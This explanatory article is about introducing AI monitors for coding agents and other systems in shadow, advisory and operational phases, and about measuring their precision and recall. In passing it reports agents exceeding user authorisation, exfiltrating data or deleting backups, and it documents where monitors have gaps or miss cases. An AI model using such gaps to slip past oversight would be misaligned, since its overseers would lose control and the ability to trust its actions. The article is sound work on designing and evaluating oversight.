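# Introducing AI monitoring systems in stages: shadow, advisory and operational phases, and the evidence needed for each step

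## What an AI monitor does and how the three phases differ

An AI monitor is an automated reviewer, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, that reads the work of people or other AI systems and flags possible problems. Software teams use monitors to check proposed code changes and to watch coding agents, AI systems that do programming tasks by running commands and editing files. Online services use them to flag risky traffic.

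Many organisations introduce a new monitor in stages because nobody knows in advance how often it will be wrong on live activity. In the shadow phase, the monitor runs on real activity and only logs its verdicts. In the advisory phase, human reviewers see the verdicts and decide what to do. In the operational phase, a verdict automatically triggers an action, such as paging staff, pausing a session or blocking a change. Each move to the next phase depends on a gate, which is a decision based on criteria the team wrote down beforehand.

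### What goes in, what comes out, and who acts

A monitor can only catch problems that show up in its input. *Code Review*, documentation from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a service in which a group of agents reads a proposed code change together with the surrounding codebase. Another Anthropic monitor checks single tool calls, the requests by which an agent runs a command or fetches a web page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results, so that persuasive text in either place cannot sway the verdict. This also removes some context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

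Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a monitor for the finished texts that an agent system sends to its user. Wu, an independent researcher, labelled 24 past incidents in that system and found that 16 had left no trace in those texts, so a better model would not have helped with any of them. For example, a process had died silently, or somebody had forgotten a deployment step.

A monitor's verdict can be a simple yes or no, but more often it has several fields: a score or confidence, a category, a severity and a reason. Wu's monitor produces all of these and quotes evidence. A mechanical rule then deletes any quotation that does not appear word for word in the text under review. If no quotations remain, the verdict reverts to "clean". Anthropic's code reviewer attaches each finding to a file and line, gives it one of three severity levels, and puts its reasoning in an expandable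 section.

Some of these fields are more reliable than others. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to label 16,118 records of episodes in which a coding agent had departed from what its user wanted. Against a reference set, the model's accuracy averaged 0.82 over six kinds of label but was only 0.64 for the severity of the damage. The two human annotators agreed on severity in just 71% of cases, so much of the difficulty is probably inherent in judging severity. A team that uses severity to decide which flags stop work is relying on one of the less reliable fields.

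*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that a monitor may determine that a case meets the rule for sending it to a person, but should not turn that classification into the decision under review. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* follows a similar rule for code, where findings neither approve nor block a change and a designated owner of the code must still approve it. Under this kind of rule, a monitor may pause a session until somebody looks at it, but may not impose a block that nobody reviews.

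### The phases as degrees of authority

The monitor flags an item when it looks like a problem, and the three phases differ in what a flag may cause. In the shadow phase, the monitor only logs the flag, which has no effect on the work. In the advisory phase, the flag goes to a reviewer, who decides what happens next. In the operational phase, the flag triggers a consequence without a person deciding the individual case, although someone may examine or reverse it afterwards.

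The model, its instructions and its input can stay the same in all three phases. Qodex, a vendor of automated code review, documents a single setting that changes its reviewer's authority. With the setting off, which is the default, every review ends in a neutral result; the vendor calls this advisory mode. With it on, a sufficiently severe finding blocks the merge, the step that brings a change into the shared code, if the reviewer has verified the finding. Wu's monitor has a similar switch with the positions "shadow" and "on". In the "shadow" position, verdicts appear in a labelled part of a daily report and do not affect quality scores or alerts. In the "on" position, they affect both. Wu's "shadow" position falls between the shadow and advisory phases, because an operator who reads the report can act on what it lists.

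A monitor's flags can be in different phases at the same time. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk model that re-examines the hits of an older and cruder classifier in an online service. Hits that the model scores as bad with high confidence, about 10% of the total, are escalated automatically. Hits that it scores as good with high confidence are cleared, and the uncertain ones stay under the old process. The paper does not disclose absolute volumes, exact thresholds or confidence intervals for this deployment, so it is evidence that such a split can run in production but little evidence of how well it works. Still, the design suggests writing a gate for one kind of flag and one kind of action, and leaving the monitor's other flags in their current phase.

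### Older report-only modes and a clash of names

Web and email security had switches of this kind well before language models. A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of the sources from which a page may load scripts, images and other content. A mistake in the list can break the site for visitors. To avoid this, a site can use a separate header, described in MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, that makes the browser report violations without enforcing the policy. *Report only*, a guide to the same header, gives the example of an image from another site. The browser blocks the image when the policy is enforced, but in report-only mode it loads the image and prints an error in the developer console. Browsers have supported this mode since 2013.

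The email version has more steps. DMARC is a protocol by which the owner of an internet domain tells receiving mail servers how to treat messages that carry the domain's name but fail authentication. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard, distinguish Monitoring Mode, in which the owner publishes the policy "none" and collects reports, from Enforcement, in which the policy is "quarantine" or "reject". According to the IETF, the standards body that published the document, owners usually start at "none" because it is easy to overlook a server or an outside firm that sends mail on their behalf, and the reports reveal such gaps. An owner may need many months of reports to be sure that none remain. The standard also has a test flag that asks receivers to apply a stricter policy one level lower, so that "reject"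 works as "quarantine" and "quarantine" as "none".

CSP and DMARC apply fixed rules, and their reporting periods test whether a rule fits the owner's site or mail. A language model adds a second uncertainty, because it can misread a case and may read the next similar case differently. Teams that deploy machine-learning models call the same arrangement a shadow run, in which the new model receives live inputs while the existing process keeps making the decisions. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) uses "silent trial" and "shadow trial" for running an AI system in its intended setting without affecting patient care.

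Neither the names of the phases nor their order is standard. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* gives guidance for automated agent workflows that write to code repositories, which need not be monitors. It starts with a report-only mode, followed by a "staged" mode in which maintainers preview the workflow's proposed changes, then "shadow evaluation", and finally direct writes to the live system. The staged mode tests whether the proposed changes are good. In shadow evaluation, the workflow writes to a safe target outside production to test whether writing works, including permissions and simultaneous runs. GitHub treats this step as optional and recommends it only where a preview is too weak a test. Readers from medicine would expect the shadow step to come before anyone sees the output, but in GitHub's sequence it comes after people have reviewed it.

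### Timing and coverage

A monitor's authority is easy to confuse with its timing. Some monitors check an action before it happens, and others read the record afterwards. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes both kinds. One system, LivePlan, compares an agent's proposed actions with patterns of severe misbehaviour, such as endless loops, and blocks any that match. Other monitors have a language model inspect the record at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working, so the agent does not have to wait.

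A late check can have more power than an early one if its result is allowed to block work. A receiving mail server can run the DMARC check while a message is still arriving, but if the domain's policy is "none", the IETF standard forbids the result to alter how the server handles the mail, so the check only reports. Anthropic's code reviewer takes an average of 20 minutes per review, and by default its result is neutral and never blocks a merge. However, a team can have its own build system read the number of serious findings and refuse the merge if that number is above zero.

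Timing limits what a monitor's authority can achieve. A monitor that reads the record an hour later can pause a session, but it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. Code review avoids this problem because the change can be held until the review is finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends putting human checks where intervention can still change the outcome.

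A third choice is coverage, the share of activity that the monitor reads. Anthropic's code reviewer can run once when a developer opens a change, after every later update, or only on request. The auto mode classifier does not check file reads or ordinary edits inside the project folder, because fixed rules let those through first. Gaps can also be accidental. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's internal monitoring of its own agents. METR found that the monitoring did not cover traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, or any of the calls that agents make to subordinate agents. Accuracy figures for the monitored traffic would not have revealed either gap.

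A monitor can be applied to more activity without gaining more authority. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the classifier as a research preview on one subscription plan, where it already reviewed tool calls before they ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* then made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and left it optional for Enterprise customers. The classifier then covered many more actions, though its power over each one stayed the same. At a constant error rate, ten times the activity brings ten times as many wrongly blocked actions, so a wider rollout deserves some scrutiny of its own.

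### Four measures of accuracy

Four measures describe how well a monitor performs, and a small table can define them. In an invented example, a monitor reads 1,000 items, of which 20 are real problems.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are real problems, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are real problems, here 15 of 64, or about 23%.

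The 49 false flags are 5% of the harmless items but 77% of the flags. People who hear "a 5% false positive rate" often take it to mean that 5% of the flags are wrong. The figures are linked by

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

Precision therefore depends on the activity being monitored as well as on the monitor. If the base rate drops from 2% to 0.2% while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls to about 3%, which means that nearly all flags are on harmless items. Recall and the false positive rate carry over between settings more easily, but only if the problems and the harmless items are similar in both.

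Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when problems are rare. The monitor in the table is right on 946 of 1,000 items, but a monitor that never flags anything would be right on 980. Some publications also give a false negative rate, the share of real problems that the monitor misses, which is 100% minus recall.

### Why a monitor starts without authority

Measuring all of this on a test set is a weak basis for switching the monitor on, because test sets differ from real activity, often in ways their builders did not think of. Before deployment, the rule-based first layer of Wu's monitor raised no false flags on four clean items. Its first run in production produced a systematic false positive, which Wu fixed while the monitor was still in shadow mode, so it never reached the scores or alerts. Four items are too few to rule out much, and this is one person's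 system, but a larger test set can mislead as well. Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of a system, and it missed 5.7%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The two sets cover different kinds of problem, and the second is small, so the gap does not measure the effect of synthetic data alone. Still, a team with only the synthetic result would have expected about a third of the miss rate found on the real actions.

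The consequences of a wrong verdict also change from phase to phase. In the shadow phase, the 49 false flags in the table are log entries that somebody reads when scoring the monitor. In the advisory phase, each one interrupts a reviewer, and in the operational phase, each one stops legitimate work. The same is true of email. Honest messages that pass through a mailing list or an alumni forwarding address can fail the DMARC check. Under "none" the failure does not affect delivery, but under "reject" the message may never arrive. The standard therefore requires domain owners to repair their legitimate mail streams before they move to enforcement.

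Missed problems also do more harm if people stop looking because the monitor is there. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who had been checking every action carefully and now hands approval to the classifier.

The progression depends on the action. When auto mode blocks something harmless, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way after one retry, which may well be less of a burden than taking ten minutes of a reviewer's time. Wrongly blocking an emergency repair could be much more serious. A gate into the operational phase therefore has to specify the action it permits, because the same false positive rate can be tolerable for one action and far too high for another.

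## The shadow phase: logging verdicts without acting on them

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers software that learns to control networks and machines, places the shadow run after tests on held-out scenarios, simulator stress tests and replay, and before a limited release. The earlier, quicker tests remove the obvious faults, so developers can use the slow shadow run to look for faults that only live activity exposes.

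### Setting up the run

The team starts by copying live activity to the monitor. The copy should come from the point where the monitor would sit in the operational phase. It should use the same format as in that phase and contain only the information available at that moment. The work should not wait for the monitor, and the monitor should have no permission to change anything. Wu made the monitor read-only because an earlier audit tool in the same system, which applied its own fixes, had caused three incidents.

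The team then fixes the model version, the prompt and the threshold, which is the score above which an item counts as flagged. Changing any of these produces a different monitor, whose results should be kept separate from the old ones. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tying the approved model version to a particular deployment, together with its prompts, sampling settings, tools and safety layers. The record should be detailed enough to show whether a change in configuration could explain a change in results. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes offline tests of a language model that removes false alarms from a secret scanner, a tool that looks for passwords and keys left in code. For every run, the developers recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and configuration, and they changed one major variable at a time.

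If the team finds a fault, it can repair the monitor and restart the count. Wu's early false positive came from a rule against repetitive filler text, which misfired on a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the 26-day window used for the decision began after that.

For each item, the monitor should log more than its verdict:

| Logged for each item | What the team can work out from it |
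|---|---|
| Verdict and raw score | How many flags there are, and how many another threshold would give |
| Reason and quoted evidence | Whether a correct flag was correct for the right reason |
| Time of the activity and of the verdict | Whether the verdict would have come early enough to act on |
| Cost | What wider coverage would cost |
| Errors, timeouts and unread items | Which activity the monitor missed altogether |
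| Versions of model, prompt and threshold | Which results belong together |

The log has to include unflagged items so that reviewers can look for missed problems among them. The log itself also needs to be checked for errors. For about two months, Wu's automated tests added roughly three made-up failure records a day to the monitor's production history. Another fault attached confidence scores to the wrong verdict. When the language model rejected a flag from the rule layer, the system recorded the model's confidence as confidence in the flag, so 90% confidence that a text was fine appeared as 90% confidence that it was faulty.

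Cost figures from a quiet period can also be misleading. Wu's monitor calls a language model only when one of its rules fires, so the 26 days without flags cost nothing in model calls and give little idea of what a busy week would cost.

### Blinding and labels

The people doing the ordinary review should not see the monitor's verdicts. Reviewers who see a flag look harder at that item, so their findings are no longer an independent check on the monitor. The team also can no longer measure how well reviewers do without the monitor.

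*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran silently for six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. A software team can similarly keep a monitor's verdicts in a log that reviewers cannot open.

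Somebody who has not seen the verdicts then labels a sample of items as real problems or harmless. The sample must include unflagged items, because flagged items alone would give precision but not recall. GitHub warns against treating the outcomes of ordinary review as the truth, even though using them requires no extra labelling. A developer may close an alert because it was wrong, but also because they have replaced the password, accepted the risk or needed to clear the alert to continue working, and the records may not distinguish these cases. GitHub recommends manual review for important or ambiguous subsets. A language model can help to pick those out, provided the team treats its output as a prediction that may also be wrong.

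Some items will remain unclear after careful review. Wu's protocol classes them as "inconclusive" and leaves them out of the precision figure. This is reasonable if the team also reports how many there are, because excluding doubtful flags can make a monitor look more precise than it is. The protocol also relied on a single annotator from the small team that had built the monitor. An annotator from outside the team would be a better safeguard.

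The labels and verdicts together fill in the four-cell table from the previous section. Another check, which takes less work, is whether the monitor flagged problems that were discovered in other ways. Under Wu's rules, any failure within the monitor's scope that a person finds first counts as a miss. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that a monitor of its internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees report only what they notice, and problems that people overlook may also be hard for a monitor to detect.

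### Live running compared with replay

A team can also run the monitor over stored records. This replay can cover a year of activity in a short time, include every known past incident, and compare two versions of the monitor on the same items. A live run is slower and may end before the rare problem that matters most occurs, but it tests the whole system, including the data feed. Stored records are often tidier than live ones because people have since filled in missing fields and corrected mistakes.

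*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this difference at the University of Michigan's hospital, using a model that estimates each patient's daily risk of a bowel infection caused by the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The model ran silently from July 2020 to June 2021 on 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of which led to an infection. The researchers later extracted data on the same stays from the hospital's research database and ran the model on it.

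They compared the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.767 live, 0.783 on the database version of the same stays, and 0.778 on database records from the year before. Performance had therefore not declined with time, and the differences between the live and stored data account for the whole drop in the live score.

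The drop was small and not statistically significant, so the study is more useful for its account of the causes. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and stored versions at least once. In data from the first half of the period, replacing the live medication history with the stored one raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days. In 46 stays, the live and replayed risk scores differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days on which the live system failed to run.

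The same comparison would work for a monitor of coding agents. The team saves exactly what the monitor received, later rebuilds the same items from the archive, and runs the unchanged monitor on both. The verdicts might differ because the archive holds the final version of a file that the agent was still editing when the live monitor read it. Language models can also give different verdicts on identical input, so the team should run some saved items twice to see how much of the difference comes from the model alone.

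*AI as an intervention* recommends both silent trials and retrospective evaluation as preparation for randomised trials, which are expensive. Developers of a monitor can sensibly use replay of past data to choose between versions and a silent live run to test the chosen one. Neither method shows how reviewers will respond to flags, because nobody sees the flags in time to respond.

### What live activity reveals

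The failed days in Michigan are an example of missing data that a replay from a complete archive would have hidden. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists missing data, delay and the number of patients for whom the model was never designed among the things to assess in a silent run. For a code monitor, the equivalent of those patients might be a programming language it handles badly or a session record too long for it to read.

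Gaps in coverage are harder to notice because an unread item leaves no verdict. Wu's monitor once spent five days reading the output of three disabled jobs while its daily runs recorded success. It also read only the last report when a source produced several in a day, a gap that went unnoticed throughout the shadow phase. Wu discovered it in late September 2026, two months after switching the monitor on. To find such gaps, the team has to count the items each source produced each day and compare the total with the monitor's log.

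A shadow run also shows how many flags a system raises on real traffic. Anthropic ran a new set of classifiers in shadow on production traffic, screening conversations with its models for dangerous content, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with a published refusal rate of 0.38% for the previous system. On a hypothetical service with ten million exchanges a day, those rates would mean 5,000 flags, compared with 38,000 refusals. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is a fair upper estimate of the false positive rate, but it does not measure recall.

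Delay matters most if the monitor will later have to stop actions before they happen. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive health, lists both timing and alert volume as things a silent phase can test. An average can hide long delays. If verdicts usually take two seconds but take two minutes when many agents are working at once, the monitor will be late during the busiest hours.

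Live activity also contains things missing from the test set. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes this point about medical images, where shadow data show the true mix of cases and the variation in how hospitals take the images. Wu's star ratings were a small example of this.

A shadow run does not test the switch to the next phase. Before turning the monitor on, Wu discovered that the program launching it never loaded the file with the mode setting. The monitor had run in shadow mode only because that was the default, and it would have stayed in that mode after Wu changed the setting to "on".

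### Silent trials in medicine

Medicine has the largest published record of shadow runs, or silent trials, though the record is uneven. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) searched three databases for trials published between 2015 and 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met the criteria.

The great majority of the studies reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer reported checking the system's outputs against a clinical ground truth established on the spot, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also paid relatively little attention to the people who would use the system or be affected by it.

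Calculating precision and recall requires reference answers to compare the verdicts with. A study that reports these figures without describing any verification may have taken its answers from existing records, which can have the same weakness as GitHub's closed alerts. A team that models its shadow run on the typical published trial could therefore produce exact figures based on labels nobody had checked.

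*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another scoping review, also concludes that shadow evaluation is not yet standardised. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov criticises some trials for using measures that were not clinically useful and others for reporting the bare minimum. No formal guidelines exist, but some are being developed by Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration led by Melissa McCradden, who would like silent trials to become mandatory. McCradden and colleagues want the trials to cover more than accuracy, including data security, the choice of thresholds, fairness to local patient groups and the fit with existing work.

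*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that shows how much a silent run can uncover. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The researchers had trained it on images of 1,643 kidneys and tested it on a random fifth of that set, where its AUROC was 0.90.

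The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020. The clinical team treated patients as usual without seeing the model's predictions, which a separate research team recorded. The trial covered 523 kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

The researchers suspected several causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and the proportions of left and right kidneys among the obstructed cases had changed. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main fault was in the image files. The training images were processed JPEGs, whereas the new ones were PNGs, only some of them processed. Applying the same processing to the new images did not help until the researchers also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them.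 The AUROC on the same 523 kidneys then rose to 0.84.

The researchers next retrained the model on the original and new data together and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The results below are for the version that used only images.

| Stage | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial, fault present | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
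| First silent trial, files corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 74% |
| Second silent trial, model retrained | 0.92 | 99% | 48% |

The AUROC recovered fully, but the false positive rate did not, which a team looking only at the AUROC would have missed. The researchers had set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but on live data the model caught 99% and raised many more false alarms. With 75 obstructed kidneys among the 711, these rates mean that only about a fifth of the model's positive predictions were right.

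The researchers had used the first trial to find the fault, so the second was an independent test. However, it combined the corrected files with a retrained model, so it does not show how much each contributed. The 711 kidneys also came from only 202 patients, many with repeated scans that the analysis treated as separate cases, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The diagnosis of the original failure is much better supported, because correcting the file format restored most of the lost accuracy on the same images without retraining.

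### When a logged flag describes serious harm

A monitor that only logs might record an agent copying customer data out of the company weeks before labelling begins and anyone reads the entry. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent deployment complicates informed consent, because a model may predict a danger without alerting the clinicians. It also complicates equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. That uncertainty justifies giving patients different treatments in a trial.

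Not acting on the monitor's verdicts is reasonable for most flags, because the monitor is unproven and the existing review continues, so nobody has less protection than before. The argument is much weaker when a flag, if correct, describes harm that somebody could still stop, since a few minutes of checking is a small burden compared with that harm.

The team can deal with this by writing an exception before the run starts. The exception names one person and a deputy who see the most severe flags as they arrive and do none of the ordinary review or labelling. It also states how quickly they must look and what they may do, which is normally to verify the problem and report it through the usual incident process. The study of coding-agent failures in the previous section found that models are less reliable at judging severity than most other things, so the exception should list concrete events,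 such as passwords leaving the network or an agent deleting backups, as well as a severity score.

The exception also has to be narrow. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents was not in a shadow phase, but its results give an idea of how many cases an exception might produce. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor read tens of millions of records in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them deliberate tests by staff. An exception for only the highest level would have produced no work, while one that included the moderate level would have produced about seven cases a day. With that many cases, the named person would in effect be running a small advisory phase.

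The exception means that the run is no longer fully blind. If the named person stops an agent, the team cannot tell whether the ordinary reviewers would have caught the problem themselves. Colleagues may also hear about the case and become more alert. To limit these effects, the team can log every intervention and give the labeller a copy of the record as it stood beforehand, without the verdict and mixed in with other items. It can then report the results with and without these cases. The comparison with human reviewers will still be weakest for the most serious problems, but in most settings that is better than logging a preventable disaster without trying to stop it.

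### How long to run

The length of a shadow run is a poor measure of the evidence it provides, which depends on how many real problems occurred during the run. The first Toronto trial recorded 136 obstructed kidneys in about five months, while the Michigan run needed almost a year and 26,864 stays to record 188 infections. Wu's monitor raised no flags in 26 days of shadow running or in the 12 live days that Wu analysed afterwards, so Wu reports its live precision as undefined. Wu concedes that these results cannot distinguish a monitor that had nothing to catch from one that cannot catch anything.

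Wu's criteria nevertheless allowed a quiet run to pass if no systematic false positive remained and costs were low, partly because changing a single setting would reverse the decision. The quiet period was decent evidence that the monitor would not raise too many false alarms, but the monitor gained influence over scores and alerts without having caught any real problems in live use.

A better stopping rule is to require a minimum number of labelled real problems. The next section covers the statistics of choosing that number. Labelling capacity often determines how long it takes to reach it. Suppose a monitor reads 2,000 items a day and 0.2% of them are real problems. Four problems pass through each day, but a team that labels 100 random items a day will find only one every five days on average. At that rate, labelling 50 problems would take 250 days, which is a strong reason to sample more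 cleverly or insert known problems.

The run should also cover the normal variation in the work. Ötles and colleagues compared their results month by month because infection rates change with the seasons, and found significant differences from the previous year only in March and May. For coding agents, this variation might include release weeks, weekends, different teams and different programming languages. The team can list these conditions beforehand and require a minimum number of items from each. If a condition won't occur for months, such as an annual data migration, the monitor can stay in shadow for that activity while advancing to the next phase for the others.

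A fixed date is still useful as an upper limit on the shadow phase. Wu had seen caution keep useful safeguards in shadow permanently, and the oldest results of a very long run may no longer describe current activity. On that date, the team should have to promote the monitor, abandon it, or extend the run and write down what evidence is still missing.

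## Measuring accuracy when real problems are rare

A monitor of coding agents may read thousands of harmless sessions for every one that contains a real problem. Most of its flags are then likely to be false, and reviewers can label thousands of sessions without learning much about what the monitor misses.

### Precision at a low base rate

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 sessions a week and 50 of them contain a real problem, a base rate of 0.05%. If the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 40 of the 50 sessions with real problems and about 1,000 of the 99,950 harmless ones. About 40 of its 1,040 flags are correct, a precision of just under 4%.

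For any number of sessions, true flags are proportional to base rate × recall and false flags to (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, which gives the precision formula in the first section. Dividing true flags by false ones gives a version that is easier to work with:

true flags ÷ false flags = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [recall ÷ false positive rate]

The example has one real problem for every 1,999 harmless sessions, and recall is 80 times the false positive rate, so the monitor raises about 25 false flags for each true one. To make half of the flags correct at the same recall, the team would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.04%. Raising recall improves precision much less than lowering the false positive rate does. Catching all 50 problems would still leave precision below 5%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 7%.

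*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this calculation for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. It assumes a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught 70% of them at the same false positive rate, that share would fall only to 58%.

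The false positive rate has to refer to the same unit as the base rate. If the 1% rate applied to single tool calls and each session contained 50 calls, the monitor would flag about 40% of harmless sessions, assuming its errors were independent.

A second-stage filter, a slower check that re-examines the flags, can improve precision considerably if, for example, it drops 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones.

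| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 40 | about 1,000 | 4% | 80% |
| After the filter | 36 | about 50 | 42% | 72% |

Precision rises about tenfold, but the filter loses four more real problems a week and cannot recover any that the first stage missed. The team has to measure the filter's two rates on flagged sessions, because the harmless sessions that the first stage wrongly flagged are harder to classify than average. A filter that clears 95% of ordinary sessions may clear far fewer of these, especially if it runs on a model similar to the first stage's.

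### Why recall is harder to measure

Reviewers can estimate precision by labelling only flagged cases. If they label a random sample of 300 flags and find 12 real problems, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 7%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

Recall also depends on the problems the monitor missed, which are among the 98,960 unflagged sessions. Reviewers who label only flagged sessions won't find them. They would see 40 true flags whether the monitor caught 40 of 50 real problems or 40 of 500.

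Axelsson pointed out that the absence of an alarm looks reassuring almost regardless of how good the detector is. In the example, 99.99% of unflagged sessions are harmless, but 99.95% would be harmless even if the monitor never flagged anything.

A related mistake is to calculate the false negative rate as a share of the unflagged cases. It should be the share of real cases that the monitor missed, like the miss rate in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for language-model monitors. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for posts in which AI agents reveal something about their owners. Annotators checked 361 posts that the classifier had not flagged and found 6 disclosures, which the paper reports as a false negative rate of 1.7%. The distinction matters most when problems are rare. If 1.7% of the unflagged sessions in the example were real problems,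 the monitor would miss more than 1,600 a week and its recall would be about 2%.

The simplest remedy is to label a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 and find no real problems. If a share m of all unflagged sessions were misses, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)^3,000, which falls to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after n items with no problems, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 98,960 unflagged sessions a week, a rate of 0.1% means about 99 misses. With the 40 true flags, that would make 139 real problems, so the first stage's recall could be as low as 29%.

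A clean sample of this size is weak evidence because monitors of very different quality often produce one. If the monitor misses 10 problems a week, as in the example, reviewers would find none of them in 3,000 sessions about 74% of the time. If it misses 40 a week (a recall of 50%), they would still find none 30% of the time. To support a claim that recall is above 70%, they would need about 17,000 sessions without a single miss. At 10 misses a week, a sample that large would contain nearly two on average, and each one found would raise the upper limit on the number of misses. The team can combine samples from several weeks, provided the monitor and the activity stay the same.

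Lawyers have the same difficulty when they search large document collections for relevant material. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that single-figure estimates are most seriously wrong when few documents in a large group are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the profession's fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, a size that guarantees a margin of error of two percentage points. In the monitoring example, a two-point error across the unflagged sessions would be nearly 2,000 sessions, about forty times the number of real problems. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can estimate recall and precision.

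### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A random sample spends most of its labels on sessions that nobody would suspect. The team can instead use the monitor's raw scores and sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. It then has to undo the imbalance by weighting. If a session had a probability π of entering the sample, it stands for 1 ÷ π sessions:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ π) over the misses found in the sample

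Suppose 2,000 unflagged sessions have scores just below the threshold and contain 8 of the 10 misses. Reviewers label 1,000 of these and 2,000 of the remaining 96,960. They should find about four misses near the threshold and probably none elsewhere. Each miss near the threshold counts double because reviewers labeled half of those sessions, so the estimate is about eight, close to the actual 10. A simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would most likely have found no misses.

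The method is much weaker at ruling out misses with low scores. Even with 2,000 clean sessions from the low-scoring group, that group could contain up to about 145 misses (3 ÷ 2,000 × 96,960), more than the limit of 99 from the random sample. A language model that misunderstands an attack may give it a very low score, and this design labels few such sessions.

The choice of weights matters as well. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily measurement at Pinterest, an image-sharing service. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score:

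weight = views × (score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, because no weighting could correct the estimate if some items had no chance. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

The researchers also simulated a population in which 0.5% of items broke the rules. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the simulated risk score became less accurate, the estimate stayed almost unbiased, but its interval widened by up to 63%. A team can therefore start with an inaccurate risk score, but it will need more labels.

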